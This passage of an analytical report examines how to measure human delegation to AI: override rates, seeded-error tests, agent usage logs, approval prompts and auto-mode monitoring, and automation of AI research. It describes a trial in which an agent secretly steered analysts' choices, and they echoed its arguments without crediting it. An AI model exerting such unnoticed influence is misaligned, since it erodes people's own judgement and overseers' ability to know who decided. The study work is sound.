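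None of these texts is a decision, and some of the AI use looks more like help than lost control. The AI share was slightly higher in complaints from areas with fewer university graduates (19.9 percent) than in those from other areas (17.4 percent). Someone who struggles to write a formal complaint may gain power over their bank by having AI draft it.

Peer reviews are closer to decisions, because they influence which research papers a conference accepts. In their 2024 study, Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 10.6 percent of the sentences in reviews for one AI conference and 16.9 percent for another. They found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the *Nature* journals. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who reported less confidence or didn't respond to authors' rebuttals. Reviewers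 seem to have used AI most when they had the least attention to give and were least likely to check what it wrote.

### Courts and parliaments

The share of AI-written complaints in US federal courts has risen quickly. For *Pro Se Automation*, Levy and Shah ran a random sample of 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through a commercial detector from Pangram Labs. The detector flagged 0.1 percent of complaints from 2019 to 2022, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). With 200 complaints a year, the last figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is small compared with the rise.

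*The New Pro Se*, a study of people who represent themselves in federal civil cases, uses a different detection method and subtracts its false alarms on older complaints. That leaves an AI share of 13.9 percent among recent complaints that did not use a standard form. The flagged complaints cite more authorities, but judges are more likely to dismiss them.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the use of such detectors on self-represented litigants. It cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. This is a good reason not to accuse an individual litigant, but a weaker objection to the trend, because the detector flagged almost nothing from before 2023 and paraphrasing would make the recent figures too low.

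Litigants wrote those complaints. No comparable series exists for judges, only isolated cases. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley released letters from two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, about rulings they had withdrawn because of errors. In each judge's office, a staff member had used an AI tool on a draft that went out before the usual checks.

Errors like these can show that a person didn't check the AI's output, which word frequencies can't show. If a filing cites a case that doesn't exist, whoever signed it almost certainly didn't look the case up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (false statements or sources that a model makes up), 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. The tracker can include only errors that somebody noticed, so it gives a minimum number of unchecked filings. It can't give the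 share of AI-assisted filings that went unchecked, because nobody has counted all AI-assisted filings.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts (British written statements and Swedish motions) and AI versions of them. To make the AI versions, they had a model summarise each text and then write a new one from the summary, much as an adviser might start from a few key points. They then applied the classifier to texts up to April 2026 and found that undisclosed AI use had increased steadily in both parliaments since 2022. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends labelling documents written with AI, but hardly any official texts carry such a label.

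A British written statement usually announces something a minister has already decided, so AI could write every word of it without affecting the policy. A Swedish motion is a proposal by a member of parliament. If the member asked a chatbot what to propose, AI influenced the substance, but the classifier would give the same result if she had only asked the chatbot to improve the wording of her own idea.

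### What public registers count

Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. The US federal inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries when it came out that December, up from 710 the year before. Agencies marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Central government departments have had to publish records since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The count was low mostly because departments were slow to complete them.

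Both registers count systems, so a tool that sorts a museum's photographs adds as much to the total as one that screens a million benefit claims. The total also rises if an agency lists one system as three, but it doesn't change if officials stop checking a system already on the list.

The registers could still become useful for measuring delegation, because they record more than which systems exist. The UK form has fields for how often officials use the tool and what a person decides or reviews. Since 2025, US rules have applied extra safeguards to AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people. This standard tests whether the AI has real authority, though each agency applies it to its own systems. If agencies also had to report how many decisions each system contributed to, and how many of its recommendations officials changed, the registers would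 provide data for estimating a delegation share and an override rate.

### How often officials overrule the system

Poland has one of the clearest official figures for how often staff override a program's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A program assigned the profile from the answers to 24 questions, and a clerk could change it. Clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases in 2014, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

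The foundation's explanations include clerks' lack of time, their fear of supervisors' reactions and their belief that the program was objective. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a person can contest a system's output only with enough time, information, incentive and mental engagement. Many of the clerks seem to have lacked at least two of these. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because ministers had used a regulation to set rules that belonged in a statute, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

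Like any override rate, 0.58 percent doesn't show whether the clerks were careless. If a clerk changes only profiles that are wrong, then

override rate = share of profiles that are wrong × share of wrong profiles that the clerk catches

and very different offices can produce the same result.

| Profiles that are wrong | Wrong profiles caught | Override rate | Wrong profiles left per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
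| 0.6% | 97% | 0.58% | about 20 |
| 5.8% | 10% | 0.58% | about 5,200 |
| 29% | 2% | 0.58% | about 28,400 |

The first office has an excellent program and attentive clerks, and the third has a bad program and clerks who approve nearly everything. A change in the override rate over time is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5 percent to 1 percent after an update, the program may have improved, or the clerks may have come to trust it too much.

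The time reviewers spend helps to separate these cases. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna disputed the account and described the program as simple sorting of routine, low-cost claims. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the program or its rules must have settled most of the refusals, whether or not they were correct. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

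### Testing reviewers with known errors

A seeded-error test plants mistakes in files to measure the unknown part of the equation, the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. If Polish clerks had caught 10 percent of planted mistakes, the estimated share of wrong profiles would have been 0.58 percent divided by 0.10, or 5.8 percent. If they had caught 97 percent, the estimate would have been about 0.6 percent, which would have meant that the program was very good. An auditor needs a fair number of planted mistakes for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

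Airports have used such tests for years. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners spot them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. US medical laboratories must process samples whose contents the testers know but the laboratory does not, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for the staff who review AI agents' work inside AI companies, and know of no published results from such a test.

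They also warn that these tests probably overstate how much reviewers normally catch, because people act differently when they suspect a test. Another problem is that planting errors makes errors more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An auditor who plants too many errors could therefore make reviewers more attentive than they usually are.

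Errors that are easy to plant in a test are not very representative of the errors AI systems actually make. A benefit refusal based on a slightly outdated rule is harder to spot than a letter with the wrong name on it, and is probably more typical of a good AI system's mistakes. An auditor who plants a wrongful refusal also has to make sure it never reaches the applicant.

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made possible a study that avoided most of these problems. Staff who answered calls about possible child abuse saw a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate, and for a time the fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though the fault had gone unnoticed. So the staff had some real authority, and human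 review does not inevitably become a formality. They also spoke to callers and could look up a family's records, so they had their own information to compare with the score.

### When there is no right answer

Seeded errors can test only decisions with a known right answer. Many official decisions depend on questions with several defensible answers, such as which costs to include in an assessment or whether to count a policy's benefits per person or per household. An AI system that settles these questions can determine the outcome without making a mistake that anyone could catch.

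Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured influence over decisions of this kind in a randomised trial published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts each used Anthropic's coding agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding it or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical choices they faced on the way:

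- whether to measure farms' success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost;
- which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms;
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether every farm should count equally or large producers should count for more.

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. A hidden instruction required the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

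In 86 percent of cases, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured. A coin flip had determined which option that was, so they would have chosen it about 50 percent of the time if the agent had no influence.

The coin flips also separate influence from agreement, which an ordinary override rate can't do. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Assuming that no analyst chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined 72 percent of the choices. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin matched that choice half the time, which brings the total agreement to 86 percent (72 + 14). An auditor with only the override rate of 14 percent might conclude that analysts had decided one choice in seven for themselves,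 when the true figure was about two in seven.

The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less direct. When the agent favoured one recommendation, analysts were 17 points more likely to make it, a difference that could be due to chance in a trial of this size. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced recommendations more through the choice of what to measure and how than by advocating one at the end.

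Most of this would not have shown up in the analysts' own accounts. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments that the agent had made, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Surveys of algorithmic management also rely on people's own reports, so they may have a similar problem.

Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to doubt that a human signature guarantees a human decision. The trial supports that doubt, though the 86 percent may not apply elsewhere. The task took about an hour, the cooperative did not exist, and both options were always defensible, so deferring to the agent had little consequence and was perhaps sensible. An official who knows her district well and has to face the applicant might resist more. The researchers who ran the trial can't tell whether the analysts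 were persuaded or simply went along. They also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as Cornelißen notes.

The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that serious flaws appeared in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An office that banned such agents to protect its staff's judgement would probably get worse analysis. It could instead have the agent present the best case for each option, or ask the analyst for her view first.

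### The SCHUFA ruling

The dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen*, began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how such scores work, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it had only produced a woman's credit score and that the bank had made the decision to refuse her a loan. That reading would have left her with almost no protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the restriction wouldn't have applied to SCHUFA, which could. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself a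 decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

It did not specify how strongly is enough. If banks refused almost everyone with a low score, their override rate was close to zero, but they might have refused many of those applicants anyway for other reasons, such as low income. Measuring how much the score itself mattered would require something like the coin flips in the Anthropic trial, but no bank could fairly assign credit scores at random.

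If a bank uses a cut-off score, its lending records can show how much the score determines its decisions. Applicants just above the cut-off are nearly identical to those just below, so a large difference in how the bank treats them must come mostly from the score. If the bank lends to 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, the score settles about 70 percent of cases near the cut-off, even if an employee formally approves each decision. A regulator could run the same comparison on any system that sorts people by a score, including one that assigns benefits or selects tax returns for audit, without asking officials how much they rely on it. The result would apply only near the cut-off, because an applicant with an excellent score and a steady income would probably have got the loan even without the score.

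## What usage logs of AI agents show

An AI agent's requests to its model pass through the computers of the company that provides the model. From logs of these requests, the company can count the agent's actions, time them and see whether anyone stepped in, without asking people how much they rely on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies based on such logs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, which people use mostly for programming. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from the first instruction to the last. The rest come from the public API, through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's model, Claude. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it studies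 these data one tool call at a time. In a tool call, the model uses a tool to do something such as run a program or send a message.

### How a model scored a million actions

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. Its researchers couldn't read the calls because of privacy rules, so Claude scored each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. The levels have no fixed criteria, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

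| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really took place. It also suspects that many of the riskiest calls, such as those that hide a way to steal access keys, were security tests.

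About 73 percent of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, which is probably an overestimate. When Anthropic checked a set of Claude's classifications by hand, the calls classified as having nobody involved were nearly always classified correctly, but those classified as involving a person sometimes didn't. For example, an agent that screens customers' messages handles text from people, but none of those people is directing it. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

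Only 0.8 percent of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because this figure counts calls rather than jobs, the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. For example, if an agent made 124 calls in each job to look up an order, check the refund policy and draft a reply, then one more to send it, 0.8 percent of its calls would be irreversible even though every job included one.

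### The longest turns and the typical turn

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median hardly changed, staying at about 45 seconds.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

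After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. One possible reason is that the number of users doubled by mid-February. If the new users took as many turns as the existing users but no long ones, the 99.9th percentile of all turns would fall to the 99.8th percentile of the existing users' turns, even if nobody had changed how they worked. Following the same users over time would avoid this problem.

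Duration is also an ambiguous measure of delegation. A faster model does the same job in less time, so turns can get shorter while people hand over more.

### Why approvals and interruptions can both change

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before taking most actions. Users could turn these prompts off, and experienced users did so more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

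The two can rise together because interruptions replace some of the rejections that users made at prompts. Without prompts, a user who dislikes a step has to stop the agent while it is working. The table illustrates this with 100 turns of ten actions each. It assumes that every action triggers a prompt when prompts are on, and that users reject 3 percent of prompts, a rate Anthropic later reported.

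| | New user, prompts on | Experienced user, prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions the user approves | 970 | 0 |
| Actions the user rejects | 30 | 0 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5 | 9 |

Approval counts probably overstate the first user's control. By that measure, the first user controlled everything and the second nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what amounts to a seeded-error test of approvals. In a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and did worse the more prompts they had already seen. This rate is very low even with two caveats. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing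 the prompts.

Dividing the override rate by the catch rate, as in the example of the Polish clerks, doesn't work here because it would imply that 22 percent of all commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Most rejections must have other reasons, such as the user preferring a different approach. Users also seem to read some requests more carefully than others, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents.

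Interruptions are better evidence that someone is paying attention, but only about 32 percent of them supply missing technical context or correct Claude. Another 17 percent happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3 percent of turns. The study doesn't show how many errors they miss in the other turns.

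Experience itself may not explain the difference either. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the start.

Counting approvals will become less useful as agents take on longer jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and lists live monitoring and reviewing actions in batches among the alternatives. Where people still approve actions, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

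Anthropic has since changed the setting that its series depended on. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Automatic approval will therefore have risen sharply since August, largely because of the new default. Before the change, 25 percent of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off.

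### Who makes the decisions in a session

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts decisions instead of approvals, which comes closer to measuring real authority. A model identified the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write).

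Claude's delegation share is about 30 percent for planning and 80 percent for execution. A shop owner who asks for a discount field on her website keeps the planning decisions and hands over most of the execution decisions, which is probably what she wants.

People who knew more about the task delegated more of the work. The agent took about five actions per prompt in a typical novice's session and 12 in a typical expert's, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. This supports the objection that handing work to AI doesn't necessarily mean losing power.

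The 70 percent figure probably overstates users' authority over plans. In the February study, Claude most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but Claude wrote the options and, as in the trial with the farming cooperative, may have influenced the choice.

Human involvement also depends on how often the agent asks for it. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If Anthropic trained Claude to ask fewer questions, users would be less involved without having chosen to be.

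### The same task in two products

Anthropic also compares products in its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude. AI autonomy has been one of the report's basic measures since January 2026, and the June 2026 edition rates it from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because Claude has to choose among many possibilities.

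Anthropic found that autonomy was, on average, 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, another Claude product. About a third of the gap arose because people produce different things in the two settings, and the rest, roughly 0.25 points, because people gave Claude more autonomy on the same tasks in Claude Code. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt from a person.

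Claude Code sessions also use the most capable models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, one of the Claude models, the difference was still 0.26 points. So people can delegate more in one product than in another even when the task and the model are the same. The comparison can't show that the product causes the difference, because someone who already wants to hand over a whole blog post may choose Claude Code for that reason.

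The 0.37-point gap is hard to interpret because a step from 1 to 2 on the scale may not represent the same change as a step from 4 to 5. The gap therefore can't be converted into a number of decisions. The scale would be most useful for tracking change, but that requires regular editions, and Anthropic did not update the Index's main page between 26 June and mid-November 2026.

### What OpenAI's logs add

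OpenAI has published similar data on its agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for June 2026 to compare Codex with ChatGPT by number of users and by output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
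| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The choice of unit changes the result, as it does when counting trades or messages on an exchange. Agents produce a lot of text while they work, so they carry more weight when usage is measured in tokens than when it is measured by the number of people. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little.

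The product's name isn't a reliable sign of delegation either. Johnston and colleagues report that 60.3 percent of Codex turns and 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. If ChatGPT handles more than about three times as many turns as Codex, most of the turns that use tools happen in ChatGPT, which the study classes as conversational.

Averages across firms hide large differences. In June 2026, the top 10% of OpenAI's enterprise customers by usage generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

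### What models can do and what people let them do

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models could handle and the autonomy that people give them. It bases this partly on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

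Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things. METR's five hours is how long a person would need to do the task, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent worked. If an agent finished a five-hour human task in 42 minutes, there would be no gap between the two measurements.

Johnston and colleagues use a unit closer to METR's. They had a model estimate, for a sample of Codex requests, how long each would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. Users count if they sent one such request in the month, and the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the work, but they do show that many more people tried to hand over a full day's work.

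Some of the remaining gap probably reflects sensible caution. If a model fails at half of five-hour tasks, its user has good reason to hand over smaller pieces or check on it. A shrinking gap, like a falling override rate, could mean either that agents have become more reliable or that people have become less careful.

### Do agents work on Sundays?

Data from Ramp, a corporate card and spending software company, suggest otherwise. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share would be about 14.3 percent. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

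The method for estimating the share of AI-written text offers a way to test this. Assume that some AI use runs around the clock and the rest follows the same weekly pattern as card spending. If *a* is the share that runs around the clock, then

*a* × 14.3% + (1 − *a*) × 6.5% = Sunday's share

This gives an *a* of 42 percent for late 2025 and slightly less than zero for the third quarter of 2026. Firms are very unlikely to have run two fifths of their AI use without a break in 2025 and then stopped nearly all of it. Sunday's share must depend heavily on something else, probably who uses AI. Programmers and start-up founders may work on Sundays more than lawyers and sales staff do. According to OpenAI, the number of enterprise Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales between February and June 2026, but only fivefold in engineering.

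Agents could have done more on Sundays even though Sunday's share of weekly use fell. Sunday use rose if total weekly use grew by more than 56 percent over the period. That seems likely, because the number of weekly Codex users more than quintupled in the first half of 2026 alone.

One part of Kharazian's conclusion, that people start most AI use, has some support from other data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Even at OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for only 2.5 hours on the day that Johnston and colleagues examined. But both companies' studies of agent sessions concentrate on interactive use. The Codex runtime figure leaves out batch jobs, and Anthropic's study of expertise excludes non-interactive use, which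 Anthropic describes as "a substantial share of activity".

Many agents in that excluded part may not need a person to start them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, finds that agents built on business platforms often start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run without human involvement. They would still be busiest on weekdays. A reader of Kharazian's post pointed out that an agent that closed every customer's ticket by itself would use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, because most tickets arrive then.

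Ramp's data are good evidence that most business AI does not yet run day and night, but they give much weaker support to the claim that people supervise most AI use. An agent's token use during working hours looks the same whether its user is reading every line or sitting in a meeting. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees did (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*), so nobody there could watch all of that work as it happened.

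### A survey of firms' plans

Some firms say they are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked respondents whose firms use autonomous agents whether those firms let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, or were working to allow this within a year. The share answering yes to either fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August.

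The two surveys are weaker evidence than the logs. They had different respondents, who chose to take part, and the August survey had only 140, of whom about 118 worked at firms that use such agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points. A fall of 19 points in a month also seems too fast to be a change in company policy. A change in the mix of job titles doesn't explain the fall, though, because the share also fell among people with the final say on buying AI, from 88 to 61 percent.

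The 56 percent also combines the 32 percent of firms with agents that already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24 percent that were working towards allowing them. If some firms dropped their plans, the total would fall even though no firm had taken back any control.

### What one provider's logs cannot show

Each provider logs only the use of its own products, so if a company moves its programmers from Claude Code to Codex, Anthropic's logs show a fall in delegation and OpenAI's show a rise, even if the programmers work exactly as before. The two providers also use different measures. Anthropic scores autonomy and attributes decisions to the person or the AI, while OpenAI reports tokens, running time and task size.

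*How are AI agents used?* (2026) studies 177,000 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software, so its data don't depend on one provider. It sorts the tools by whether they let an agent perceive something, reason about it or act on it, and estimates their popularity from downloads. Growth in downloads of action tools could be an early sign that agents are doing more than reading. But downloads don't measure how often a tool is used, and only 2,467 of the 11,174 tool packages that allow actions have download data. The data also exclude private tools that firms build for themselves.

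A provider sees only part of each job, even for its own customers. Anthropic may record that an agent wrote a credit assessment, but not whether a loan officer read it, whether the bank used it or how much money was at stake. The customer could supply some of this information, though not always easily. The AI Agent Index found that 12 of its 30 agents gave users no way to monitor usage, or only a warning when they reached a limit.

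The most useful additions to each session's record would be what started the run and who acted on the result. A provider might be able to record what started the run, since a typed instruction differs from an automatic trigger. The customer would have to report who acted on the result, because only a bank, for example, knows whether anyone looked at a credit assessment before the bank refused the loan.

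## How AI companies measure the handover of their own research

A company that builds AI agents and uses them in its own research can log what an agent did and find out whether a researcher read the result before acting on it. AI companies could therefore measure delegation from start to finish, which few other organisations can do. Their research includes training and testing the next models, so staff who hand it over give up some influence over the systems that other people will later delegate to.

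### Six levels of automation

O\*NET, the US database of occupations, is too coarse to measure how much of their research AI companies have handed over to AI. One of its tasks for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could mean almost anything. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, covers watching a model in training, catching problems and getting the run back on course. The researchers split a task if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times.

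They then rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column is an illustration.

| Level | Label | Who does what | A training run has stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | A researcher finds the fault alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then, for instance with lookups | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
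| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent plots the data she asks for |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | She names three possible causes and the agent tests each |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks the agent to fix the run, then approves the repair |
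| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

AI "leads" at AL4, which Epoch AI defines as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". The researcher's role at this level is close to that of the approver in the scale of agent autonomy. She keeps formal authority over the result, but the level does not measure how closely she looked at it.

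Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings quite subjective. They also warn that a list of today's tasks could become misleading. For example, AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and they could make progress in ways that no human researcher uses.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

Anthropic applied the scale to its own research and development (R&D) in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things: how much of the work AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company measured the first:

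1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured part reached AL5. At least 64 percent was therefore at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

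The rise since February may make the change in how people worked look more sudden than it was. Work counts toward the 26 percent only when it moves from AL3 to AL4, so one better model could move many categories to AL4 at once, even if AI was already doing large parts of the work in each. The shares at all six levels in both months would show how much work had moved between levels.

A percentage of "work" also depends on how much each category counts. Suppose a lab divides its work into four categories. AI leads fixing bugs and drawing charts, which take staff 10 hours a week each, and people lead designing experiments and interpreting results, which take 40 hours each. AI then leads 50 percent of the categories but only 20 percent of the hours. If categories were weighted by current staff hours, each would also count for less once AI took it over and people spent less time on it. Fixed weights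 would avoid this, but they would gradually go out of date.

The rating is the weakest step, since one Claude model judged how much another had done. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear. When Anthropic hand-checked Claude's classifications for its study of tool calls, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The same mistake here would make the 26 percent figure too low. Anthropic could test for it by having researchers rate a sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

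### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

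At that time OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An agent workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, whether the work leads to a dead end or a breakthrough. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the ratio does not measure discoveries, successful experiments or researchers' productivity.

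OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added success rates. Agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing code for inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI's definition of an "intern" requires no particular success rate, so a system that fails at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks can still meet it.

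Success rates measure delegation only when combined with how much people hand over:

share of work that agents complete = share of work handed to agents × success rate

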